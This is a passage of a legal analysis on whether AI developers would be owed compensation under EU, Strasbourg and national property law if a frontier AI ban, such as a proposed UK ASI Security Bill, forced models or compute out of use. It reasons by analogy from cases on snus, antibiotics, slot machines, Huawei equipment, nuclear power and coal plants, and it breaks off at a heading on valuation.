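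Under the AI Act, providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties for such models, whereas providers of newer models had to comply from the start. Developers could cite these two years as evidence of what the EU considers a fair transition period, but the time is meant for tasks such as writing documentation and running safety tests. A legislature that thought a model was dangerous would be unlikely to want it left in use for that long.

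A member state acting alone would face an extra obstacle. According to the first recital of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises it. Recitals are introductory text and are not binding, but a developer could use this one to argue that a national ban is unlawful regardless of Article 17. The state would reply that the Act does not affect its powers over national security.

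The state might also have to notify the Commission of the draft law and wait three months before adopting it, as EU law requires for many national rules that prohibit a product or an online service. If the state fails to give a required notification, national courts must refuse to apply the rule.

### The Charter test

Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting almost any Charter right, including property. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and either serve an aim the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. It must also be proportionate and necessary.

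The Court of Justice's approach to restrictions on property is older than the Charter. In *Hauer* (1979), Liselotte Hauer had been refused permission to plant vines on her land in Rhineland-Palatinate. While she was contesting the refusal, the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, temporarily banned new vineyards because Europe was producing too much wine. The Court held that the ban had not deprived her of her land, because she could still sell it or use it for something else. It also held that the ban was not a disproportionate and intolerable interference that damaged the very substance of her right.

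Hauer's position resembles that of a developer that keeps its chips but may not train its next model, since neither has lost an existing product. The developer could point out that the vineyard ban was short and part of a plan to reform the wine market, whereas a frontier AI ban might have no end date.

Developers would also rely on Article 16 of the Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. It covers things that are not possessions, such as the freedom to carry on a trade or choose a contractual partner, so a company that had only planned a model could complain under Article 16 even though it would have no property claim. But the protection is weak, because the Court said in *Sky Österreich* (2013), a case about football broadcasts, that public authorities may limit this freedom in a broad range of ways. The Court usually considers Articles 16 and 17 together and reaches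 the same result on both.

When the EU legislature makes political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments, the Court of Justice asks only whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate for its aim, not whether it was the best one available. The legislature must still show that it considered the relevant facts.

The Firearms Directive case shows that little evidence may be enough to uphold a ban. The Commission had proposed the new rules within days of the Paris attacks of November 2015, without a formal impact assessment. The Court held that the legislature did not need one, because it had enough other information, including earlier studies. The Court also rejected the Czech Republic's argument that the directive breached the right to property. The directive let member states allow people who already lawfully owned the banned weapons to keep them, so its main effect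 was on future purchases. A ban that ordered developers to delete existing models would be harder to defend on this point.

The EU courts review a Commission decision about one model more closely than they review a law. They leave complex technical judgements to the Commission but check that its evidence is accurate, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. A developer could therefore challenge the particular tests behind an Article 93 request, which it could hardly do with the general studies behind a law.

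### Tobacco, antibiotics and precaution

Snus is a moist tobacco that users put under the lip. The EU has banned its sale since 1992, but Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined. The manufacturer Swedish Match lost challenges to the ban in 2004 and 2018.

Swedish Match's main complaint about the EU ban on snus was that cigarettes, which are more harmful, stayed legal. In 2004 the Court of Justice replied that snus was new to the markets concerned, so the legislature could stop it before it became established. In 2018 the company and a consumer group argued that snus helps smokers quit, but the Court thought the evidence uncertain and left the choice to the legislature. An AI developer that argued that older models are also dangerous would probably fail, because a legislature may stop the next generation and tolerate the current one.

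The Court also held in 2004 that a company has no property right in its market share, which it described as a momentary position exposed to changing circumstances. This seems less generous than the Strasbourg court's protection of an established clientele, so a developer claiming for lost customers should avoid the term "market share".

*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) is the most useful EU case on disputed science. Farmers fed animals low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to speed their growth. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, withdrew the drug's authorisation because the practice might help bacteria that infect people become resistant to antibiotics. Farmers had about six months to stop using it. Pfizer was the world's only manufacturer, and the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in data from Denmark.

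The EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the withdrawal. It held that the EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and they may depart from their experts' opinion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The court added that protecting public health can justify even substantial losses for some businesses.

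Developers would say that loss of control over a future superintelligence is the kind of hypothetical risk the judgment excludes. In 1998 scientists already knew that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics but disagreed about whether farm use would affect people, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. The EU could answer with tests of existing models' hacking and biological skills. Those tests would support a ban on models with such skills better than a ban based only on computing power. The AI Act has a panel of independent scientists, and a legislature that went further than the panel advised would have to explain why.

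### Losses without payment

The Court of Justice has kept Article 17's promise of compensation for deprivation narrow by treating severe measures as limits on use.

*Booker Aquaculture* (2003) concerned disease outbreaks among turbot and salmon at Scottish fish farms. The authorities ordered the companies to destroy or slaughter their fish to stop the diseases spreading, under rules that implemented an EU directive, and paid no compensation. The Court held that property rights did not require compensation because the measures were urgent, the companies could sell healthy-looking fish that had reached commercial size, and fish farming carries a known risk of disease. It also stressed that the companies kept their farms and could restock them.

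A government that ordered the destruction of model weights would rely on this case, but the comparison is weak on the most important points. The disease had already destroyed most of the value of the fish, whereas a working model may be worth a great deal when the order is made. A developer under a permanent ban also could not start again with a similar model, as a fish farmer could with similar stock. The case would help the government more if testers had found a specific dangerous fault and the developer were free to train a safer replacement.

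The Court took the same view of a restriction on land in *Sātiņi-S* (2022). The company, based in Latvia, owned peat bogs in a protected nature area, where the law forbade it to plant cranberries. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that member states may choose to compensate owners for conservation measures, but that this does not mean EU law obliges them to. The company knew about the restriction when it bought the land, whereas most AI developers could not have known about a ban in advance.

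The company also ran a fish farm and wanted payment for fish eaten by protected birds. It had already received €30,000, the maximum under the EU's rules on small subsidies to fisheries. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Compensation schemes for losses resulting from environmental protection measures*, the Court held that Article 17 did not require full compensation. The Court also treated voluntary compensation of this kind as possible state aid, a subsidy that EU competition rules restrict. A member state that wanted to set up a generous fund for companies hurt by an AI ban might therefore need the Commission's approval first.

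### The Hungarian slot machine ban

Unlike the measures in these cases, Hungary's October 2012 ban on slot machines outside casinos closed a lawful industry almost overnight. The arcades that ran the machines had licences with no end date. In November 2011 parliament had raised the arcades' tax and given them until January 2013 to switch to machines connected to a central server, at about €10,000 each.

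Hungary's bill to ban slot machines outside casinos reached parliament on 1 October 2012, passed the next day and came into force on 10 October. The operators' licences lapsed a day later. Parliament held no public consultation and provided no transition period, compensation or appeal. Casinos could keep their slot machines, and two of the three casinos belonged wholly or partly to the state. The casinos' income from the machines then rose by 500% to 800%, according to the facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Laurus Invest Hungary Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2015).

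Five companies sued the Hungarian state for 8 billion forints over its ban on slot machines outside casinos, and the Budapest High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Berlington* (C-98/14, 2015), the Court held that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services across borders. Protecting people from gambling addiction and crime could justify it, but only if Hungary was really pursuing those aims, and consistently. The Hungarian court had to consider whether expanding casino gambling was compatible with those aims.

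The Court then considered how Hungary had introduced the ban. A business cannot expect the law never to change, but it can object to the way a change takes effect. A legislature that revokes licences to carry on an economic activity must provide either a long enough transition period or a reasonable system of compensation. The judges cited *Vékony*, the Hungarian tobacco case, but their rule is stricter than the Strasbourg court's because it always requires one or the other.

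The judges also noted that a business suffers more if it has made costly investments to comply with one set of rules and the legislature suddenly withdraws them. This could help AI developers in much the same position as an arcade that had just bought new machines. For example, a company might spend heavily to bring an older model into line with the AI Act by August 2027, only for a member state to ban the model a few months before that deadline.

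The rule in *Berlington* concerns licences, which AI developers do not have. Developers could argue that it should still protect them because its reasoning comes from legal certainty, a general principle that protects businesses with and without licences. The government could answer that a licence is an official permission on which a business may rely, and that nobody gave AI companies one. The Court has not decided the point, but the developers' argument seems better, because it would be strange to give less protection to an activity that was so clearly lawful that it needed no permission.

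The Court said that its examination of the restriction on services also covered the right to property, so it did not need to examine Article 17 separately. A developer challenging a national ban could therefore win on free movement without proving that its model weights are possessions. The case would need a cross-border element, which an AI company serving customers in several member states would have.

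The Court confirmed that Hungary would have to pay damages if its breach was sufficiently serious and had directly caused the operators' loss. The operators have since won their claims in Hungary, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*, which relies on a summary by their law firm.

Twenty-seven companies, one of them from California, had also applied to Strasbourg. They argued that suing in Hungary was pointless because its courts had never held the legislature liable for breaching EU law. In September 2015 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the applications inadmissible. It considered that the Court of Justice's ruling gave the companies a reasonable prospect of damages, and that the EU test closely resembled its own under A1P1. Five of the companies were already suing, so their applications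 were premature, and the others could still bring the same kind of claim. In an EU country, a developer must therefore try domestic remedies, including a damages claim under EU law, before applying to Strasbourg.

### Huawei equipment in Estonia

*Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24) is the pending case most relevant to AI, because it involves national security, advanced technology and equipment that was lawful when its owner bought it. Elisa Eesti, the subsidiary of a Finnish telecoms group, is one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators. The core of its network came from Ericsson and Nokia, but the radio network that connects phones to the core came from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*.

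Estonia began requiring operators to get a permit for the hardware and software in their networks. In March 2022, Elisa applied for permits for the Huawei equipment it was already using in its 2G to 4G networks and for 5G equipment it planned to add. In November the authorities decided that all of it threatened national security. They allowed Elisa to use the 5G equipment until the end of 2025 and the rest until the end of 2029. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Estonia / Tallinn Administrative Court / Case No. 3-22-2556, CJEU Case C-354/24* gives these dates and describes Elisa's argument that the decision amounted to expropriating its 4G equipment. The Tallinn court asked the Court of Justice whether a permit that expires before the equipment's useful life ends is a deprivation of property.

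Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta thought that a member state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). But she thought the state remains subject to EU law when it invokes national security. It must assess the particular equipment, its use and the risks, and may not act on a general suspicion. Her opinion, given on 19 March 2026, does not bind the Court. Advocates General advise it independently, and the judges often follow their advice.

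Ćapeta also considered that the EU courts cannot themselves judge how risky a manufacturer is, because this requires deep technical, political and security knowledge. In her view, national judges should instead check whether the authorities have given reasonable explanations, and may need special techniques for secret evidence. The authorities can rely on risk assessments by EU bodies, even non-binding ones. A member state that banned frontier AI could similarly cite evaluations by the Commission's AI Office, but it would need evidence about the kinds of models it was banning, not just about AI in general.

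On property, Ćapeta concluded that the Estonian decision limited Elisa's use of its equipment but did not deprive Elisa of it. A company in this position is not normally entitled to compensation unless the national court finds the burden disproportionately heavy. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) stresses that the order did not require compensation, since Elisa could use the equipment for several more years. Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026) lists a right to fair compensation among the opinion's main points. Both summaries are accurate but incomplete, and the exception for disproportionately heavy burdens is likely to produce more litigation than the general rule against compensation.

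The most detailed guidance is about the time allowed to adapt. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, Ćapeta would have the national court ask whether Elisa had long enough between the date the change in the law was first proposed and the last day of permitted use. If not, the court should consider reasonable compensation. It should also weigh the importance of network security against the market risks that a prudent operator could have foreseen.

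Her starting date is less favourable to owners than the date the law was adopted, which the Strasbourg court used in *Svit Rozvag* and *Vékony*. If the Court of Justice agrees with her, a government could count the time a bill spent in parliament as part of the transition period. A frontier AI ban that took two years to negotiate in Brussels and then applied after three months would give developers 27 months on her count. Developers could reply that many bills fail, and that a company cannot sensibly close its laboratory each time somebody proposes a law. This reply is stronger for a bill from an individual MP than for a formal Commission proposal, which usually becomes law in some form.

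An AI ban would probably be harsher than the Estonian decision. Elisa had more than seven years to keep using its older equipment and could buy the same service from another supplier. According to Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*, Elisa had replaced most of its network with Nokia equipment by the time of the opinion, although it said some hardware had become unusable. A frontier developer could not continue the banned activity by switching chip suppliers. Ćapeta's exception for a disproportionately heavy burden would therefore apply more readily to a small specialist developer than to Elisa.

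Jones Day expected a judgment before the end of 2026, but none had been reported by early December. Once there is a judgment, the Estonian court will have to apply it to Elisa's losses. A Danish court has already ordered the state to pay a telecoms company about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, as Xu (2026) reported in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*.

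According to Covington, the Commission has proposed changes to the Cybersecurity Act that would let it require operators across the EU to remove components from high-risk countries. If the EU adopts them, judges may have to decide how far the ruling's reasoning also binds the EU itself.

### Getting into court

An owner with a good argument under Article 17 may still struggle to get a court to hear it. Article 263 TFEU lets a company ask the General Court to annul an EU measure addressed to it. The company can challenge other measures only if further conditions are met, and for legislation it must show that the law concerns it directly and individually.

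The test for individual concern dates from *Plaumann* (1963), in which a German fruit importer challenged a Commission decision about the duty on clementines. The Court held that importing clementines was a business that anyone could take up, so nothing distinguished Plaumann from other importers. Companies challenging a ban on training models above a certain level would probably fail the same test, even if only three companies in Europe could afford such training, because another could in theory take it up.

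The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 relaxed the conditions for challenging "regulatory acts", but in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), about the EU's ban on seal products, the Court held that the term does not include legislation. In *Codorníu* (1994), a Spanish winemaker met the *Plaumann* test because an EU regulation stopped it from using a trade mark it had held since 1924. A developer might try to rely on its intellectual property in the same way, although it would be unwise to count on this.

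Most owners would have to go through the national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid but cannot strike it down themselves. The English High Court referred Swedish Match's challenges in this way. However, a directly applicable EU ban might leave no national decision to challenge, and no company would want to commit an offence to get a hearing. A developer could instead ask the national authority for permission to train a model and challenge the refusal, or seek a declaration if national law allows one. A member state can challenge EU legislation without showing any special interest, as the Czech Republic did, so developers might do better to persuade a sympathetic government to sue.

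The provider of a model that the Commission ordered off the market would have a much easier route to court. The Commission might argue that there is nothing to annul because Article 93 uses the word "request", but a request backed by the threat of a fine looks binding. The provider would have only two months to sue, and if it missed the deadline, it could not normally raise the same objections later in a national court. A cloud company that hosted the model would still have to show that the decision concerned it individually.

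Even a quick claim might not save the product, because a case can last more than three years and few AI models would still be worth selling by then. Pfizer could sue directly because of its role in the authorisation procedure, and it asked the court to suspend the ban until judgment. The court refused, and gave its final ruling more than three years after the ban was adopted.

### Damages from the EU

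Under Article 340 TFEU, the EU must compensate for damage its institutions cause. A company has five years to claim and does not need to show individual concern, so it can claim damages for a law it could not ask the court to annul. But it must prove that an institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused the company's loss. A breach through legislation is usually serious enough only if the institution manifestly and gravely exceeded its discretion. This is difficult to prove because the legislature may choose any measure that is not manifestly inappropriate.

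Owners might prefer to accept that the ban is lawful and seek only compensation. The Court of Justice largely ruled this out in *FIAMM* (2008). The EU had lost a World Trade Organization dispute over its banana import rules, and the United States retaliated with 100% duties on unrelated European goods. FIAMM, an Italian battery manufacturer, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases, asked the EU to cover their losses. The Court held that EU law does not make the EU liable for the effects of lawful legislation.

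The judges left open a narrow possibility that legislation could itself be unlawful if it intolerably damaged the very substance of property rights or the freedom to trade, perhaps precisely because it provided no compensation. A developer should therefore argue that the lack of compensation makes the ban unlawful, without conceding that the ban is valid. This argument would be most plausible for a company forced to destroy a valuable model it had built lawfully.

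A member state is easier to sue than the EU for the same loss. Courts review a national ban more strictly, and a state that ignores a clear ruling such as *Berlington* risks a finding that its breach was sufficiently serious. If several governments wanted a ban, adopting it through the EU would greatly reduce the risk of damages.

Owners could not sue the EU in the Strasbourg court because the EU is not a party to the Convention. They could complain about a member state that enforced the EU ban, but the court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it does only what EU law strictly requires. It applied this presumption in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), which concerned an aircraft that Ireland had impounded under EU sanctions against Yugoslavia. An owner can rebut the presumption by showing that the EU's protection of its rights was manifestly deficient, and a developer that no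 EU court had agreed to hear would have the best chance of doing so.

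## National court rulings on phasing out a technology

National courts, which hear property claims before they reach Strasbourg, may apply a text that protects owners better than A1P1, because the Convention sets only a minimum.

Denmark's constitution requires full compensation for expropriation. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that places an unreasonable burden on owners. The Dutch constitution also protects property, but it forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against it, so Dutch owners rely on A1P1 instead. *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court* (Levashova, 2023) notes that they invoke it frequently. British owners have no constitutional guarantee of property.

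These national guarantees would protect developers less against an EU ban. The Court of Justice held in *Melloni* (2013) that national courts may not use a constitution to undermine the primacy of EU law. A Danish developer could invoke the Danish constitution against a Danish ban, but probably not against an EU regulation.

### Denmark's order to remove Huawei equipment

TDC NET, Denmark's largest digital infrastructure operator, built part of its fibre network with Huawei equipment from 2011 and signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2020. A 2021 law gave the authorities power to prohibit such agreements on security grounds. In April 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered the company to remove the equipment by the end of 2026, according to doi.dk's *TDC wants compensation for replacing equipment* (2026). The state did not regard the order as an expropriation, so it paid no compensation.

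Denmark's 2021 law, published on Retsinformation, the official legal database, allows a ban only if milder measures cannot protect state security effectively. If a ban amounts to expropriation, the state must pay full compensation. The law therefore leaves the courts to decide, case by case, who should bear the cost.

TDC NET sued for 195 million kroner, arguing that the order was unlawful and in any event an expropriation. On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court held that the order was lawful but was an expropriation, and awarded 80 million kroner plus interest. The court explained, as quoted by Xu, that TDC NET had built and maintained the network in good faith since 2011 and that the ban in practice meant replacing all of it. The court added that the order was directed specifically at TDC NET and "went beyond ordinary regulation".

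According to B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026), the state had argued that TDC NET renewed its agreement when it was already clear that Huawei had spied on the company. The court still awarded TDC NET compensation, but less than half of what it wanted, because its calculation of its loss was too uncertain.

The ruling is not final. The state has asked the Danish Supreme Court to decide whether there was an expropriation at all (B.T., *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret*, 8 July 2026). As of 9 July, TDC NET was considering its own appeal over the amount (Jacobsen, *Huawei-sag fortsætter*, 2026).

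Even if TDC NET's award survives, it would give little guidance on A1P1. The Advocate General in *Elisa Eesti* treated a similar Estonian order as only a control of use. TDC NET did better because Danish constitutional law gives weight to how severely a measure affects an owner and whether it targets that owner, and requires full compensation for expropriation.

#### The EU's plan for high-risk suppliers

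The same argument could soon arise across the EU. The Commission's proposed changes to the Cybersecurity Act, published in January 2026, would give mobile operators 36 months to remove key components from suppliers the EU lists as high-risk. The Commission expects this to cost billions of euros, while operators and Chinese business groups have warned that the cost would be much higher.

An operator's loss is hard to measure partly because it is unclear what to count. Operators replace network equipment every few years anyway, so the price of new equipment overstates the loss if the old equipment was nearly worn out. But an operator may also have to pay engineers to do the work early, run two systems at once and accept higher prices from the remaining suppliers. TDC NET's partial award suggests that judges will not simply accept an operator's own figure.

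An EU-wide rule would also weaken one of TDC NET's best arguments, because it would not target a single company. Operators that had relied heavily on Huawei would still pay far more than their competitors, and the legislature would need to show that it had considered this difference.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002. The law gave each plant a remaining volume of electricity to produce rather than a closing date, and companies could transfer volumes between plants. In December 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, according to Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that represented E.ON.

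The Fukushima disaster followed in March 2011. By the end of July, parliament had withdrawn the extension and set fixed closing dates for the first time. Eight reactors lost their right to operate almost immediately, and the rest were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall complained to the Constitutional Court, partly because the new dates would close some plants before they could produce the volumes of electricity the state had guaranteed them (Wilhelm and Grittmann 2016). The companies did not object to the 2002 decision to end nuclear power.

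On 6 December 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the country's nuclear phase-out law. Its press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), describes the law as largely a reasonable limit on property that respected legitimate expectations and equality. The judges rejected the claim of expropriation, which in German constitutional law requires the state to acquire the property and not just end its use, however great the loss.

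According to the headnotes in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the electricity volumes were not "stand-alone property rights" either. The court nevertheless protected them as part of each company's right to use its plant.

The German court's reasoning on risk would help a government defend an AI ban. The judges gave parliament particularly wide latitude over nuclear power because an accident could cause extreme harm. They also let it respond to Fukushima, although the disaster had revealed no new danger in German reactors, because parliament could take account of the public's reduced willingness to accept the risk. By analogy, a serious AI accident abroad might justify a ban in Britain even if no British laboratory had caused a similar one. The comparison is less useful until such an accident happens.

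The companies won on two narrower points:

- RWE and Vattenfall could not use all the volumes from 2002 in their own plants before the closing dates. The law put them at a disadvantage compared with competitors that could.
- Companies had invested in their plants between October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 2011, when the government reversed it. Parliament should have compensated them for investments that the reversal made worthless.

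The German constitutional court's ruling made the utilities eligible for some compensation, though they had demanded large sums (Wehrmann, 2016, *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*). They got nothing for losing most of the extra 12 years of operation. The court reasoned that parliament had granted those years as a matter of policy and that the companies had not earned them through their own investment.

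#### The delay in paying

The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to correct the law. In 2020, after a complaint by Vattenfall, it held that the amendment parliament passed in 2018 did not meet this obligation. The amendment was to take effect only after the European Commission had approved it or confirmed that approval was unnecessary, and that condition was never properly met. The amendment also required companies to try to sell their unused volumes first, without telling them what terms they would have to accept.

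In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration claim. EnBW was paid for lost investments although it had not joined the constitutional complaint.

Most of the settlement money was for unused electricity volumes. E.ON, whose claim was mainly for investments made over a few months, received much less than Vattenfall, which had lost the use of rights granted years earlier. An AI developer that could claim only for recent spending should expect to be treated more like E.ON. The settlement came almost ten years after the 2011 law.

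### The Dutch coal ban

The Dutch cases are the most useful for Britain because the judges applied A1P1 itself. In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity, but allowed older plants to burn it until 2025 and the newest until 2030. The law offered no general compensation, and its hardship clause covered only an operator that the ban affected disproportionately compared with other coal operators.

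The German companies RWE and Uniper sued over the Dutch ban on generating electricity from coal. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to the campaign group SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*. On 30 November 2022 the Hague District Court rejected the claims in three judgments. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, the court accepted that the ban interfered with property, but found that it was proportionate and that the law took sufficient account of the owners' interests.

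The companies appealed, and the Hague Court of Appeal upheld the result on 24 June 2025. They could then appeal only to the Dutch Supreme Court, within three months. It is unclear whether either did.

#### Uniper's plant

Uniper's case shows the judges' reasoning most clearly. The company decided in April 2009 to build a coal plant on the Maasvlakte, part of Rotterdam's port, at a cost of about €1.6 billion. The plant began producing electricity in 2014, so the 2030 ban would apply after only about 15 years, although such plants can run for decades.

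Uniper did not dispute the aim of the ban but argued that the law was a de facto expropriation, because converting the plant to biomass or hydrogen would be unprofitable and its lease allowed only a coal or biomass plant on the land. The appeal court (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025) put the burden of proof on Uniper and applied a test that the Dutch Supreme Court had set in 2016, when it upheld a ban on fur farming. Under that test, there is no de facto expropriation if an owner whose business has to close keeps some economic interest in its assets or some meaningful use for them.

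Uniper's own publicity weakened its case. Its 2022 sustainability report had praised the locations and infrastructure of its coal plants, and it had announced a hydrogen project on the Maasvlakte that was eligible for an EU subsidy. It also held a lease of about 79 years on a valuable industrial site, and the judges thought the port authority might well agree to change the terms. A minister had told parliament that the law would be in a sense an expropriation if there were no other way to use the plants. The judges gave this remark no decisive weight because it was not a full legal assessment.

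The judges then assumed in Uniper's favour that the plant would have to close and that the interference would be very serious, but they still ruled against the company.

#### Foreseeability and the transition period

The judges relied mainly on foreseeability, asking what Uniper should have expected when it committed the money in April 2009. They reviewed government statements from 2003 onwards and found that ministers had welcomed new coal plants only if the plants fitted future climate policy. An official energy report of July 2005 warned that a coal plant built then would last until about 2050, by which time it could no longer emit carbon dioxide. In June 2007 a minister said that investors would have to allow for this in their financial forecasts.

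In 2008, Uniper's predecessor wrote to Rotterdam's city government that it expected to capture the plant's emissions on a full scale by 2020 if the necessary infrastructure was available. Full-scale capture never happened. The judges held that Uniper should have realised that the state might stop the emissions in some other way if carbon capture failed. They required only that a coal ban fall within the range of measures a careful company should have expected, even if nobody had mentioned one in 2009 and no existing law provided for one.

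Uniper objected that the state had encouraged it to invest because new coal plants would make the energy supply more secure and keep prices low. One minister had written in 2003 that an investor must be certain a coal plant could still run in fifteen years. The judges replied that the encouragement did not remove the condition attached to it, and neither did an environmental permit with no end date. Uniper may have hoped that the government would eventually prioritise cheap electricity over the climate, but it did so at its own risk.

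Parliament set a ten-year transition period, the longest that would still let the Netherlands meet its international climate obligations, and Uniper could use its plant without restriction until it ended. The judges gave this some weight but said it did not settle whether Uniper should receive compensation. A long phase-out may therefore not be enough on its own to avoid compensation.

Uniper also argued that plants abroad would produce the missing electricity and emit carbon dioxide instead. The judges accepted that this might reduce the benefit of the ban but left the choice to the state, which has wide latitude on climate policy. AI developers will similarly argue that work would move to California. Their argument is stronger in one respect, because Uniper conceded that the ban had some benefit and a developer might not.

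#### RWE's Amer plant

RWE's case about its Amer plant was weaker. The plant opened in 1993, and RWE acquired it in 2009 and gradually converted it from coal to biomass, with €2.3 billion in state support. When the ban began to apply to it in January 2025, the plant already ran entirely on biomass. RWE said the plant would have to close in 2027, when the biomass subsidy was due to end, because it could not go back to coal.

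The Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) classified the coal ban as a control of use and attributed any closure mainly to the end of the subsidy. Even on RWE's account, the plant would close only six years before the end of its technical life, so the harm was moderate at most. An AI developer that had already moved its chips to other work would have the same difficulty blaming a ban for losses that had another cause.

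The Dutch state did pay one owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million. The coal ban required its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam to stop burning coal at the start of 2020, without the five or ten years that other plants had. The payment was a political decision, not a court award, but it fits the pattern in the Strasbourg closure cases.

### How the three cases differ

| | Denmark: TDC NET | Germany: nuclear exit | Netherlands: coal ban |
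|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Over 3½ years | None for eight reactors, up to 11 years for the rest | 5 or 10 years for most plants |
| Official encouragement | A trade body said the state had earlier approved the equipment | A law extended the plants' lives months before the reversal | Ministers welcomed new plants if they cut emissions |
| Singling out | One company | A whole industry, with extra harm to two companies | All coal plants |
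| Other uses | None for the network, which needed total replacement | Few for a reactor, but companies could transfer some volumes | Biomass, hydrogen or a valuable site |
| Payment | 80 million kroner, under appeal | About €2.43 billion by settlement | None ordered by a court |

The results seem to depend more on what owners could reasonably have relied on than on how much notice they had. The German companies were compensated for investments made under a law that had just allowed them to continue, whereas Uniper had been told it could continue only if it solved a particular problem, which it had not done. The length of notice does not explain the results, because TDC NET had more time than most of the Strasbourg claimants and won, while the owners of some German reactors had no notice and failed to have the closures overturned.

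The comparison is limited because the Danish and German courts applied national constitutions and the German compensation was negotiated. A British judge would probably find the Dutch reasoning easiest to adopt.

### Which case a frontier AI ban would resemble

#### An order against one company

A suspension notice under the ASI Security Bill would most resemble the Danish order. Both deal with a security risk, address one company and may affect equipment it bought lawfully. But the draft Bill lacks the Danish rule that the state must pay in full if a ban amounts to expropriation. Parliament could add such a rule without estimating the cost in advance. It would probably have a narrower effect than in Denmark, because British courts seldom treat a restriction on use as an expropriation.

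The Danish comparison is less exact on the loss itself, because TDC NET, like Elisa, could keep its business by changing supplier.

In March 2011, before the new law, the German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. RWE challenged the order against its Biblis plant, and the courts found it unlawful, partly because the authority had not heard the company first. E.ON complied without going to court and later sued for about €380 million. A Hanover court rejected the claim in 2016 because E.ON could have challenged the orders at the time. A developer that receives an emergency direction should therefore challenge it promptly, even if it intends to comply.

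#### A general ban with a long phase-out

A ban on all developers with several years' notice would resemble the Dutch law, and owners would probably lose a legal challenge. The notice would also help them more than it helped Uniper, because a three-year phase-out could cover most of an AI chip's useful life, whereas ten years covered only part of a power station's. Data-centre buildings and long-term electricity contracts last longer than chips, but they have other uses.

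The British government would find it harder to prove that a ban was foreseeable. Dutch ministers had told investors for years, in specific terms, that emissions had to fall. British ministers have opposed a ban and have been much vaguer about what else they might do. If the government wanted to rely on the Dutch reasoning, it could announce now that it welcomes frontier development only while developers can show that their systems remain under human control, and repeat this whenever it promotes investment. A developer that then went ahead and could not meet the condition would be in much the same position as Uniper.

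However, the public debate about AI would help the government. In its 2022 judgment in RWE's case, quoted in a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the court expected international companies to follow developments that might lead to restrictions. It expected them to be especially alert if society is debating whether their activity is acceptable at all, as it clearly is with frontier AI. In *Svit Rozvag*, public disapproval of gambling was not enough, but the operators there held licences.

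The Dutch judges assessed foreseeability as of the date of the investment. Uniper made one large investment, but AI developers buy chips repeatedly, so this test would give different answers for different purchases. A court might find that a developer could not have foreseen a ban when it signed a data-centre lease in 2022 but should have expected one when it ordered more chips in 2027.

#### A ban that reverses a recent policy

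A ban would be more like the German reversal if Parliament had first passed a law to promote frontier development. The German ruling would then support compensation for money companies spent in reliance on that law, but not for the profits they expected from it. Ministerial speeches would be a weaker basis for compensation, since the German companies had relied on a statute.

A licensing scheme could create the other kind of German claim. Suppose a government gave each developer a fixed amount of computing power to use for training over five years, then banned training after two. Developers with unused allowances would be in a similar position to RWE and Vattenfall, particularly if their competitors had been able to use theirs.

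#### The Bill as drafted

The ASI Security Bill fits none of the three cases well, because it would apply to everyone after three months and has no provision for payment. The nearest parallels are the eight German reactors and the Hemweg plant, which also had little or no time before they had to close. Germany reduced the companies' losses by letting them transfer unused electricity volumes to other plants, and the Netherlands did so by paying Vattenfall. A British government that wanted to keep the three-month deadline could similarly, for example, pay developers for the unexpired part of contracts they had signed before the Bill was introduced, or help them transfer reserved computing power to hospitals, universities and other users that the ban does not affect.

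## How much would be owed

The sum a state owes depends first on whether it took property or only limited its use. If it took the property, judges start from the property's value. If it only limited the use, they ask what the owner lost because the state acted unfairly, which is usually much less than the property's value.

### When the state takes property

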